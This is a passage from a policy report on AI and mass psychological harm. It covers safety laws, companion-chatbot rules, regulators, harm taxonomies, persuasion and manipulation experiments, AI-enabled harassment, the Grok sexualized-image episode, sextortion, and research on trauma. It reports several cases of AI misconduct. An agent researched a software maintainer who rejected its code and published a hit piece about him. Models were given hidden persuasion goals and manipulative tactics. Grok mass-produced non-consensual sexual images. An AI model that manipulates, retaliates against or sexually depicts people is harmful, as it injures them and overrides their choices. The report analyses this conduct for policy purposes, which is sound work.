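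Winning that argument wouldn't help most victims. If a thousand people became psychotic after separate conversations, a court would probably see a thousand incidents. The release of a faulty update could arguably count as the single incident, but the model would still have to do one of the three listed things. Agreeing with a delusion isn't on the list, and neither is encouraging a suicide, which California treats as a separate crime from murder.

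Psychological harm is most likely to qualify through extortion. For example, a model acting on its own might blackmail several hundred teenagers with fake sexual images, leaving more than 50 with lasting post-traumatic stress disorder. This could qualify if "serious injury" includes psychiatric injury and a court treats the campaign as one incident. It probably wouldn't qualify if a criminal supervised every step, even though the teenagers would be just as ill. Google's manipulation threshold has the opposite gap, because it requires a human to misuse the model.

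The reporting rules are similarly narrow. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York. Such incidents include a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a death or bodily injury caused by losing control of a model or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights. A suicide that followed ordinary chatbot use would usually be none of these, but a signatory of the EU Code might have to report it within ten days.

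Both laws let companies choose their own thresholds. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for its frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). Fines can reach $1 million in California. In New York, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company could voluntarily add psychological harm to its framework. But both laws define a framework as a set of procedures for catastrophic risks, so it isn't clear that either state could punish the company for ignoring that addition.

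New York seems more likely than California to widen its definition of catastrophic risk. Starting in 2028, New York's new AI office must publish a yearly report, in which it can recommend changes to any part of the law. California's yearly review, which begins in 2027, covers which models and developers count as frontier, but not which risks count as catastrophic.

### Laws on companion chatbots

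US states have mostly treated chatbots and mental health as a product safety issue. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve laws require companies to detect when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer those users to help. Most of the laws bar a company from offering its chatbot in the state without a protocol for doing this. Several also cover other dangers, such as severe emotional crises and eating disorders. The New York, California and Hawaii laws were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

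Ten of the twelve add protections for minors, generally including steps to prevent emotional manipulation and dependency. Connecticut goes further and bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. This looks a lot like a capability threshold, because the company has to withhold the product for what it could do, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

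California has added a requirement that looks even more like those in frontier safety frameworks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. A company that lets children use its companion chatbot will have to assess the risks before it releases a new or substantially modified version (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The assessment must cover severe psychological harm to children and describe the company's steps to reduce it. Independent auditors will check compliance. Most of these rules apply from July 2027.

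Adam's Law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, which probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as virtual friends. This wider coverage matters because nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 publication from GAO, the US government's audit office.

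A company can already be required to assess severe psychological harm before a release, and California's legislature evidently considered the concept clear enough to put in a statute. Such a law is still hard to draft. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analyzed in committee, covered severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child". This standard keeps a company from being liable for every unusual reaction, but read strictly, it could exclude a child with an eating disorder or early psychosis, who may be in the most danger.

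New York took a different approach in October by prohibiting particular behaviors. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that from January 1 a companion chatbot may not flatter users under 18, encourage secrecy or unhealthy behavior, or suggest that it is a real person with emotions. The attorney general can seek damages and have the chatbot shut down, a much harsher penalty than the RAISE Act's fines. The ban on flattery could be read to cover "Well done on your essay," and Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, pointed out that several categories are broad or undefined, so it is hard to tell prohibited behavior from ordinary responsiveness.

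These laws give adults much less protection. An adult who talks about suicide should get a referral, but most of the laws do little to protect one who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot.

### China's rules and the US Federal Trade Commission

China's draft rules apply to adults as well. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft on services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from aiming to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or make them addicted. Providers would have to watch for extreme emotions and dependence and intervene when they found them, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a human take over a conversation if a user threatened suicide. The comment period ended in January 2026, and the final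 rules may differ.

The draft also required a security assessment once a service had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The big US developers' frameworks have no such threshold for reach. The threshold is crude, since a service's size doesn't determine how harmful it is, but it is easy to check, and a company can't avoid it by arguing that its service is safe.

A drawback of the rules is that a company has to monitor people's emotional states to notice when someone is becoming dependent, and many people would be unhappy to have a chatbot provider do this on government orders.

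In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a law specific to AI. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. In 2026 it began a broader investigation into potential consumer and safety risks, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. The FTC confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News. Eight states sued OpenAI the same month under their own consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

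A practice is unfair under federal law if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, which no frontier safety framework does. But it also says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. The FTC would have an easier case if it could point to medical bills, a physical injury or a false claim about safety.

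### What government evaluators test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research body within the science and technology ministry, tests models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also runs experiments on political persuasion and studies people's emotional reliance on chatbots. A team it shares with the Home Office works on criminal misuse, including child sexual abuse material. The institute probably does more work on psychological harm than most of its foreign counterparts.

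The institute has no power to stop a release. Developers give it access voluntarily, and the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU Code remarked that it has no regulation to enforce. If it found a model alarmingly manipulative, it could tell the developer, advise ministers and publish the result.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements, and its remit is narrower. When the Commerce Department reorganized it in June 2025, the priorities were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center may therefore test a model thoroughly without examining its psychological effects, such as how it affects a depressed user.

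The EU's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but staffing may limit how fully the office can use them. The Code's chairs recommended that the office's safety unit grow to 100 people, and praised the British institute for recruiting better.

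British test results could still matter in Europe. When signatories identify systemic risks, they must take into account relevant information from bodies that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the Code gives the international network of AI safety institutes as an example. A British finding about emotional reliance could therefore make it harder for a company to leave public mental health off its list of systemic risks.

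The Code also requires independent outside testing for each systemic risk, except when a model is similar to one already assessed or the company can't find a qualified tester. The second exception might often apply to psychological harm, because testers need both significant expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, and few psychiatrists have much experience testing language models.

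### How harm taxonomies would classify one case

A harm taxonomy sorts risks or incidents into categories. Safety frameworks could draw on one, since they need a name for the harm they cover and a way to tell when it is severe.

Suppose a man with no psychiatric history talks to a general-purpose chatbot for several hours every night. Over six weeks, it goes along with his growing belief that his neighbors are poisoning him. He then spends a month in hospital with psychosis. Nobody intended this, and he has no physical injury.

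The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, sorts risks by subject and cause. In the same year, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, defined AI incidents, serious incidents and disasters separately. Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harm. The US standards agency NIST lists twelve risks in its *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use generative AI.

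| Scheme | Where the case fits | How the scheme grades it |
|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Overreliance and unsafe use; caused by AI, unintentionally, after release | No severity scale |
| OECD definitions | Harm to a person's health | A serious incident, if a month in hospital counts as serious harm |
| CSET framework | Mainly intangible harm to an identifiable person | Records whether harm occurred, with no general scale of severity |
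| NIST profile | "Human-AI configuration", which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement | No fixed scale; each organization sets its own priorities |
| EU Code | Serious harm to a person's mental health | Reportable within 15 days if the developer suspects the model led to it |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Outside the definition of catastrophic risk | Not reportable |

The categories are mostly sensible, and a developer that wanted to include emotional reliance in its framework could use an existing one. CSET's distinction between tangible and intangible harm could mislead people, though. Anyone who counted only tangible harms would record a broken wrist but miss a month of psychosis, which is mainly intangible.

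The four taxonomies do little to distinguish harms by scale. If the same thing happened to 10,000 people, the case would stay in the same category under the MIT, CSET and NIST taxonomies. The OECD has a higher level, "disaster", for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may exceed the community's capacity to cope. Ten thousand patients in one city might qualify, because they would overwhelm its hospitals. The same number spread across a continent probably wouldn't, since each hospital would admit only one or two more people than usual and might never connect the cases.

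## Can AI systems manipulate people on a large scale?

Experiments on tens of thousands of people leave little doubt that AI models can change people's minds in a single conversation, at least about politics. It is much less clear that anyone could use this ability to shift the opinions of a whole country, because researchers pay participants to listen, while a propagandist has to get people's attention first.

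### Persuasion, manipulation and psychological harm

Most persuasion is harmless. Akbulut and colleagues call influence manipulative only if it bypasses a person's ability to reason. But experiments can measure whether people changed their minds far more easily than they can measure why. The main measure of success in Google's own manipulation studies counts everyone who moved in the model's direction, including people persuaded by a good argument.

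Persuasion and manipulation don't have to cause distress. Someone who votes for a candidate because of a chatbot's lies may feel happy about it. Conversely, a chatbot that tries to scare someone out of getting vaccinated might frighten them without changing their mind, and an experiment that measured only beliefs would record no effect.

The persuasion experiments therefore provide evidence about one part of mass psychological harm, the loss of control over beliefs and choices, but very little about distress or illness.

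### What makes a model persuasive

The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In three experiments, 19 models tried to persuade a total of 76,977 people on 707 political issues. The researchers had trained some of the models specifically to persuade. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

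Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by a hypothetical 6 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would raise that to about 9. Making the model larger or tailoring its messages to the individual seemed to matter less.

Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring messages to individuals makes them more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which messages written for a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They suggest that differing definitions of personalization may partly explain the disagreement among researchers. A few facts about someone's age and politics are also a poor substitute for what a chatbot could learn about them over a year.

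According to Hackenburg and colleagues, the more persuasive models worked by quickly finding and presenting a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This makes it hard to say whether the models were persuading people or manipulating them. Someone who weighs factual claims is reasoning, but they can't check each claim during the conversation, and if many are false, their reasoning won't protect them from being misled.

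These results are a problem for frameworks that focus on each new, more capable model. If training and instructions matter more than size, an older model that someone has trained to persuade could be more dangerous than a developer's newest model. Anyone who can download a model's weights could do this training after release. OpenAI's 2023 plan to test specially trained versions would have addressed this, but the company abandoned such tests for persuasion when it dropped persuasion as a category.

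Akbulut and colleagues also cite studies in which AI models persuaded people more effectively than political consultants, or than humans with a financial incentive to succeed. On OpenAI's old scale, a model as persuasive as a randomly chosen person rated Medium. A model that outperforms professionals has presumably passed that level, but it isn't necessarily the "country-wide change agent" that OpenAI had in mind for High, because being good at one-to-one conversations doesn't enable a consultant to sway a country.

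### Google's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google tried to test manipulation more directly. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, recruited through crowd-working sites. The studies covered public policy, investing and health.

Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups of about the same size:

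- **Manipulating model:** these people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- **Goal-only model:** these people chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to manipulate. Its prompt told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Cards:** these people read a set of information cards that favored one side, and did not use AI at all.

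Afterwards, participants gave their views again and had a chance to act on them. Depending on the subject, they could sign a petition or ask to speak to an adviser. They could also give up some or all of a small bonus to support a campaign group, back their investment strategy or try a food supplement. The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

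The table shows where the groups differed by more than chance would easily explain.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Switched sides | Signed a petition or asked for advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Investing | Both models beat the cards; the manipulating model did best | Both models beat the cards | No clear difference | Both models beat the cards |
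| Health | The goal-only model did worse than the cards | The manipulating model beat both the goal-only model and the cards | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The cards were also biased, so these results measure how much a conversation adds to the effect of one-sided reading. The models' total influence could well be larger, since the cards probably swayed some people too.

The manipulative tactics seem to have added surprisingly little. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the manipulating model's messages contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The goal-only model used these tactics in 8.8% of its messages, without being instructed to, and changed people's minds about as often as the manipulating model did.

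Some tactics may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model might have appealed to fear mostly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

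The weak result for health isn't very reassuring. Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, and the researchers think its built-in safety rules may be part of the reason. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group, so the model might have looked more dangerous if compared with a less effective set.

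Results also differed significantly between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to act on health and policy questions, even though their existing views strengthened less. A company that tests only Americans could therefore miss effects in other countries, and one that measures only beliefs could miss effects on behavior.

### How Google turns a study into a judgement

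Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains how the company decides whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level. For manipulation, it goes roughly like this:

1. **Google works out how manipulation could cause severe harm.** It considers economic, physical, psychological and societal damage, and concentrates on the areas where its experts think severe harm is least remote. It leaves out the wrong of being manipulated in itself, because the framework is about what a model's capabilities could lead to.
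2. **It tests the model on people.** Google runs its early-warning tests for the first public release of a new frontier model.
3. **It compares the results.** The model's effect is set beside that of material without generative AI and that of earlier models.
4. **It checks the alert threshold.** This lies a little below the CCL.
5. **It judges whether the model has reached the CCL.** Google allows a margin for weaknesses in its tests and its assumptions about how harm would happen. If it can't rule out that a model has reached the CCL, it adds safeguards on that basis.

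Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI material but showed no significant improvement over earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical capability level (CCL).

The hardest part is estimating severe harm from experimental results. Nobody knows how many petition signatures in a study would correspond to a stolen election. For cyberattacks, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cases of the past 15 years and asked experts how much each stage cost, which gave it a way to estimate what a model might do by saving attackers money. It describes no method this concrete for manipulation, and it calls the research in that area "nascent".

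Comparing a model with its predecessors can also mislead. If earlier models were already quite persuasive, then "no significant improvement" means the new one is quite persuasive too. Several small improvements, each too small to be significant, could add up to a large one. A fixed alert threshold helps, provided Google doesn't raise it as models improve.

Google's list in step 1 includes psychological harm, but the studies measured participants' beliefs, small commitments and opinions of the model, not whether they became anxious or depressed. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still cause psychological harm.

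Google has assessed newer models since the Gemini 3 Pro result of November 2025, and that result can't show whether Gemini 4 Argon reaches the manipulation CCL. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, October 2026) includes a chapter on manipulation with independent outside testing. Its assessment against the manipulation CCL is about eleven pages long, roughly twice the length of the one for weapons.

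xAI, another American developer, also runs such tests. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation, along with weapons and cybersecurity, among the dangerous capabilities the company assesses under its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. An earlier xAI framework, published in August 2025, had no threshold for persuasion.

### Shanghai's yellow line

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, reached a more worrying conclusion about models from mid-2025. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), it tested 18 models and sorted them into three zones for each risk. If a model is in the green zone, below the yellow line, its developer can release it and keep monitoring it as usual. If it crosses the yellow line, the developer should add safeguards and control the release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development,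 release or both until the risk is low enough.

Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation because they influenced people effectively, but none crossed a red line. No model crossed even the yellow line for cyberattacks.

Shanghai and Google may disagree less about what the models can do than about where to set the threshold. Shanghai counts a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", particularly if the model used unfair means, but apparently also if it argued honestly. A model that persuades people through honest argument might therefore also end up in the yellow zone. Google's alert threshold is meant to warn of severe harm, and a model can be very persuasive without coming close to that.

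In the laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had newer models try to persuade other models, so the results are not evidence about people. AI45Lab's web summary of the update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, gives success rates of 82.2% to 98.8% in the main test and 65% to 94% in a voting exercise. The main test counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, however small.

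Models are poor stand-ins for people in studies of manipulation. Liu and colleagues used records of human behavior and explanations of how people resist persuasion to train models to resist manipulation, which cut the models' opinion shifts by up to 62%. If models needed this training to resist as humans do, they were probably easier to manipulate than people to begin with. Akbulut and colleagues also found that the persuading model used more manipulative tactics in artificially generated conversations than it did with real people.

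The update does support the finding from the human experiments that some smaller models persuaded better than larger ones, so a developer can't assume that a small model is safe.

### From one conversation to a whole population

Laboratory experiments remove most of the obstacles a propagandist would face. Google's participants had to exchange at least five rounds of messages with the model. In the policy studies, they couldn't leave the browser window, which kept them from looking up the fictitious campaign groups but also from checking anything the model told them. Outside the laboratory, most people scroll past a political message, and those who read it can check its claims or ask a friend.

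Voters will also hear from the other side, so if two parties use equally persuasive models, much of the effect may cancel out. Fraud is different because no rival campaign is urging the victim to keep their money in the bank. Google's results on investing may therefore carry over to real life better than its results on policy, although a real victim would have far more to lose than a one-dollar bonus and might be more careful.

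How long an effect lasts also matters. Google's participants gave their final answers right after the conversation, so these studies can't show what they believed a month later. Some harms happen even if the effect is brief. A person who transfers their savings to a fraudster can be ruined even if they change their mind the next morning, and a vote counts even if the voter regrets it within a week. But a change in someone's view of vaccines or of a minority group does little lasting damage if it fades in a few days.

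Some made-up numbers show how quickly a laboratory effect can shrink in a real election. Suppose an election has 10 million voters, and a conversation with a propagandist's chatbot changes the vote of 5% of the people who take it seriously. The propagandist gets the chatbot in front of 1% of voters, or 100,000 people, and half of them take it seriously. That changes 2,500 votes. If half of those people drift back before election day, 1,250 changed votes remain, which would decide only a very close race.

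Now suppose someone secretly controls the instructions of a chatbot that 3 million of these voters already use, and a third of them ask it about politics. Because they start the conversations themselves, the chatbot can win over 25,000 voters with the same 5% effect and the same drift.

This suggests that hidden instructions in a popular chatbot could be more dangerous than a stranger's propaganda bot. Google's goal-only model is a fairly good test of that danger, since its instructions could look innocent to anyone who found them. But a framework that guards against outside attackers would do little if the person giving the instructions ran the company, because the developer would be policing itself.

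Months of contact with the same chatbot could make the effect larger, because people may come to trust the chatbot and it may learn which arguments work on them. The effect could also shrink if people get bored or notice that the chatbot keeps pushing the same view. We can't tell from Google's studies which is more likely. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that future work might test, and people are most likely to talk to a chatbot for months in these settings.

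### Influence operations and elections

Influence operations usually work through posts, fake accounts and videos, and the people they target may never talk to a chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues did not test this use of AI. Google DeepMind (2026) likewise describes the CCL as a way to track models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in "direct human-AI interactions". A model that wrote a million propaganda posts might therefore do enormous damage without doing anything these studies measure.

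Researchers can count the fake accounts or AI-made advertisements in elections, including those of 2026, but this measures the effort behind an operation rather than its effect, which is much harder to measure. To estimate the effect, they would need to know who saw the material and compare them with similar people who didn't. Ideally, exposure would be random, as in a laboratory experiment, because otherwise the people who saw the most propaganda might be the ones who already agreed with it.

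AI companies would struggle to do this research alone. A developer that catches an influence operation can see what its model wrote, but the social media platform knows who read it, and neither may know how those people voted. This weakens OpenAI's case for relying on monitoring after release. Monitoring can expose an operation and help stop it, but it can't easily show whether the operation changed anyone's mind. If nobody read the posts, researchers also learn little about how persuasive the model would be if someone else used it and reached more readers.

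Developers can at least test whether their models would help manipulate people. *APE*, a test from the safety research group FAR.AI, measures how often a model tries to persuade someone, whether or not it succeeds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models almost always tried when the topic was controversial or a conspiracy theory. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics, but none refused every time. In later tests, GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse, so developers can't assume that a new version will be as cautious as the last.

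## What do coordinated harassment and traumatic synthetic content do to people?

Online harassment and fake sexual content can leave people seriously ill, and some victims have killed themselves. AI has made it easy to target very many people with either, though this usually causes many separate injuries rather than a single catastrophe. The evidence on traumatic content is weaker. People who watch more graphic coverage of an attack report more stress, but it isn't clear how much of that stress comes from watching.

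### What AI changes in harassment

Someone who wanted to harass a stranger used to have to research the victim, write the accusations and keep going for weeks, and most people lose interest. A model can do all of this with very little effort from the user, so a person who could once torment a few people can now torment many. It can also tailor each message to the victim's job or family, which makes a threat harder to dismiss than a generic one.

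Fabrication probably matters most. Blackmailers used to need a real intimate picture, so people could partly protect themselves by never sharing one. Now a blackmailer can fake one from an ordinary photo, and can fake a voice from a short recording.

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked a software volunteer's reputation with little visible human effort. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, had closed the agent's code submission because the project wants a human involved in new contributions. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him (Willison, 2026). According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373*, the agent had researched him first, and it accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

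In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story using AI-generated quotations falsely attributed to him, and had to retract the article.

The agent's owner came forward anonymously a few days later and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. Whether a human ordered the post matters to a safety framework, because that would make it misuse rather than misalignment, and companies guard against the two differently. Shambaugh had argued before the owner came forward that it hardly mattered, since one person with a hundred agents could do the same to thousands of people. He did not report any lasting psychological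 injury, and plenty of people supported him, but someone more isolated might have coped much worse.

### The Grok images

The largest documented case involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photos or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports more than 4.4 million Grok images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

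The two main estimates of how many were sexual come from the New York Times and a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

| | Conger and colleagues | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | A random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualized images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
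| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | Just over 3 million in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children |

The figure for children comes from 101 images in the sample, and with sampling error alone the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the total as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That is a little too strong, because the figure is an estimate and the group's definition of a sexualized image is probably wider than the legal definition of such material.

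Nobody knows how many people the images depicted. The campaign group did not examine the original photos or prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the victims were celebrities and others seemed to be ordinary X users. Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 per person. At the same ratio, 1.8 million images would depict roughly 160,000 women. This is a crude guess, since Grok's users may have behaved differently.

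X restricted the feature to paying users on January 8, and the following week it stopped Grok's account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's own app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Wired found dozens of non-consensual fakes on Grok.com in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

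Regulators started quickly and then slowed down. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January and began deciding in October whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The EU opened a case on January 26. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists serious harm to "physical and mental well-being" among the risks that X may have failed to assess. That case was still open in early December. X had published three annual risk reports by then, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok.

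The EU has also banned AI systems for making non-consensual sexual images. Since December 2, companies can't offer an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against producing such images (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still accessible there (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

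Software for undressing people in photos existed long before Grok did this, but no huge social network had offered it to everyone and published the results. A test for new and dangerous capabilities might therefore have raised little concern. Testing propensity would have taken an afternoon, since it only required checking whether the model would undress a stranger in a photo when a user asked.

Victims also have trouble getting the images taken down. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They describe 50 members, 46 of them women, as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography, but they found manipulated images still online for only eight, all women. Most of the others had a page linking their name to an image generator, or a search result that remained after the content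 was gone. Even an empty search result could be distressing, but the audit didn't measure such effects.

### Sextortion

Sextortion means threatening to publish sexual images of someone unless they pay, send more images or do something else the blackmailer wants. The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations received more than 13,000 reports of financial sextortion of minors between October 2021 and March 2023. The reports involved at least 12,600 victims, mostly boys, and at least 20 suicides.

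Most of those cases predate image generators that are good and easy to use, and the figures don't show how many involved AI. In June 2023, the FBI warned that blackmailers were turning ordinary photos from social media into fake sexual images. CBS News reported that a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky killed himself in February 2025 after a blackmailer demanded $3,000 to keep an AI-generated nude image of him private.

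The FBI's figures work out to about one known suicide for every 630 known victims. The true rate could be lower, because many victims never report what happened, or higher, because some families never learn why a child died.

### What happens to the victims

Most research on image-based abuse concerns real pictures. Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) surveyed 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49 for *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’*. Among those threatened with the release of an image, 80% reported distress consistent with moderate to severe depression or anxiety, compared with 75% of those whose images had been distributed. A threat therefore seems to be about as distressing as distribution, and AI makes threats very easy to make.

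These percentages describe symptoms on a questionnaire, not diagnoses, and some of the victims would have been distressed anyway, so a comparison with non-victims is needed. Ruvalcaba and Eaton (2020) made one in a survey of 3,044 American adults, about one in twelve of whom had been a victim of non-consensual pornography at some point. Female victims had lower psychological well-being and more physical symptoms than women who had never been victims.

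Evidence of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) comes mostly from smaller studies. Bates (2017) interviewed 18 female survivors, who described PTSD, anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts. Interviews like these show that severe harm happens, but they can't measure how often.

For sustained harassment, the best numbers concern young people. John and colleagues (2018) reviewed 33 studies of cyberbullying covering more than 150,000 people under 25. Victims had about 2.4 times the odds of self-harm and 2.6 times the odds of a suicide attempt, compared with non-victims. Some of this gap must exist because bullies often pick on people who are already lonely or depressed. It's hard to believe this explains all of it, particularly when a teenager with no known problems dies within hours of a blackmail threat.

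There is much less clinical research on people depicted in fakes. They are spared one part of the harm, betrayal by a partner they trusted with a real picture. But classmates and employers may not be able to tell that the picture is fake, and the victim has to live with their reaction either way. The harm is probably similar in kind, but nobody has good evidence on whether it is as severe on average.

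### What graphic images do to the people who see them

The best-known study of traumatic media coverage looked at coverage of the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. In the weeks after the bombing, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2014) surveyed 4,675 people in Boston, New York and the rest of the United States. They asked how many hours a day people had spent on coverage of the bombing in the first week, and about symptoms of acute stress, such as unwanted memories and being constantly on edge.

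People who followed the coverage for six or more hours a day reported more acute stress than people who were at the bombing. Many people at the site were unhurt, and the survey measured stress symptoms, not injuries or grief, so the result doesn't mean that the coverage did more harm than the bombing.

*It matters what you see* (Holman, Garfin and Silver, 2024) reviews the follow-up research. In the Boston sample, people who saw bloody images more often had more post-traumatic symptoms and functioned worse six months later, even after the researchers adjusted for total hours of coverage. After the 2016 shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, LGBTQ+ and Hispanic respondents reported more acute stress, partly because they followed the news more. People who were more distressed after one tragedy also watched more coverage of the next.

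The association between media exposure and stress symptoms also appears outside the United States and in events other than terrorism. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms* (Robert, Stene and colleagues, 2021) replicated it among 1,760 people in France after the November 2015 attacks in Paris. In China, *Media exposure predicts acute stress and probable acute stress disorder* found that 6.3% of participants probably had acute stress disorder early in the COVID-19 outbreak, and that those who spent more time on news about the outbreak were more likely to be among them.

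None of these studies tested synthetic images. The closest evidence is an experiment, described by Holman and colleagues, in which people looked at gory photographs. The experimenters told some participants that the pictures were real and told others that they were fake, using false Hollywood copyright notices. Men found the pictures less upsetting when they believed they were fake, but women rated them as equally negative either way. A label saying "AI-generated" may therefore help some viewers and do little for others, although rating a picture as unpleasant is very different from developing a disorder.

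DSM-5, the main American psychiatric manual, doesn't count exposure through television, films, pictures or other electronic media as a cause of PTSD unless the exposure is part of someone's job. A person who has nightmares for a year after watching a video at home can't get the diagnosis on that basis, but a content moderator with the same symptoms after watching it at work can.

### Content moderators

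Moderators, who review posts and remove those that break the rules, see far more of this material than anyone else. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In Kenya, 144 former Facebook moderators volunteered for psychiatric assessments as part of another lawsuit, and the doctor found severe PTSD in 81% of them, the Guardian reported in December 2024. People who join a lawsuit over an illness are much more likely to have it, so the 81% figure does not represent moderators in general.

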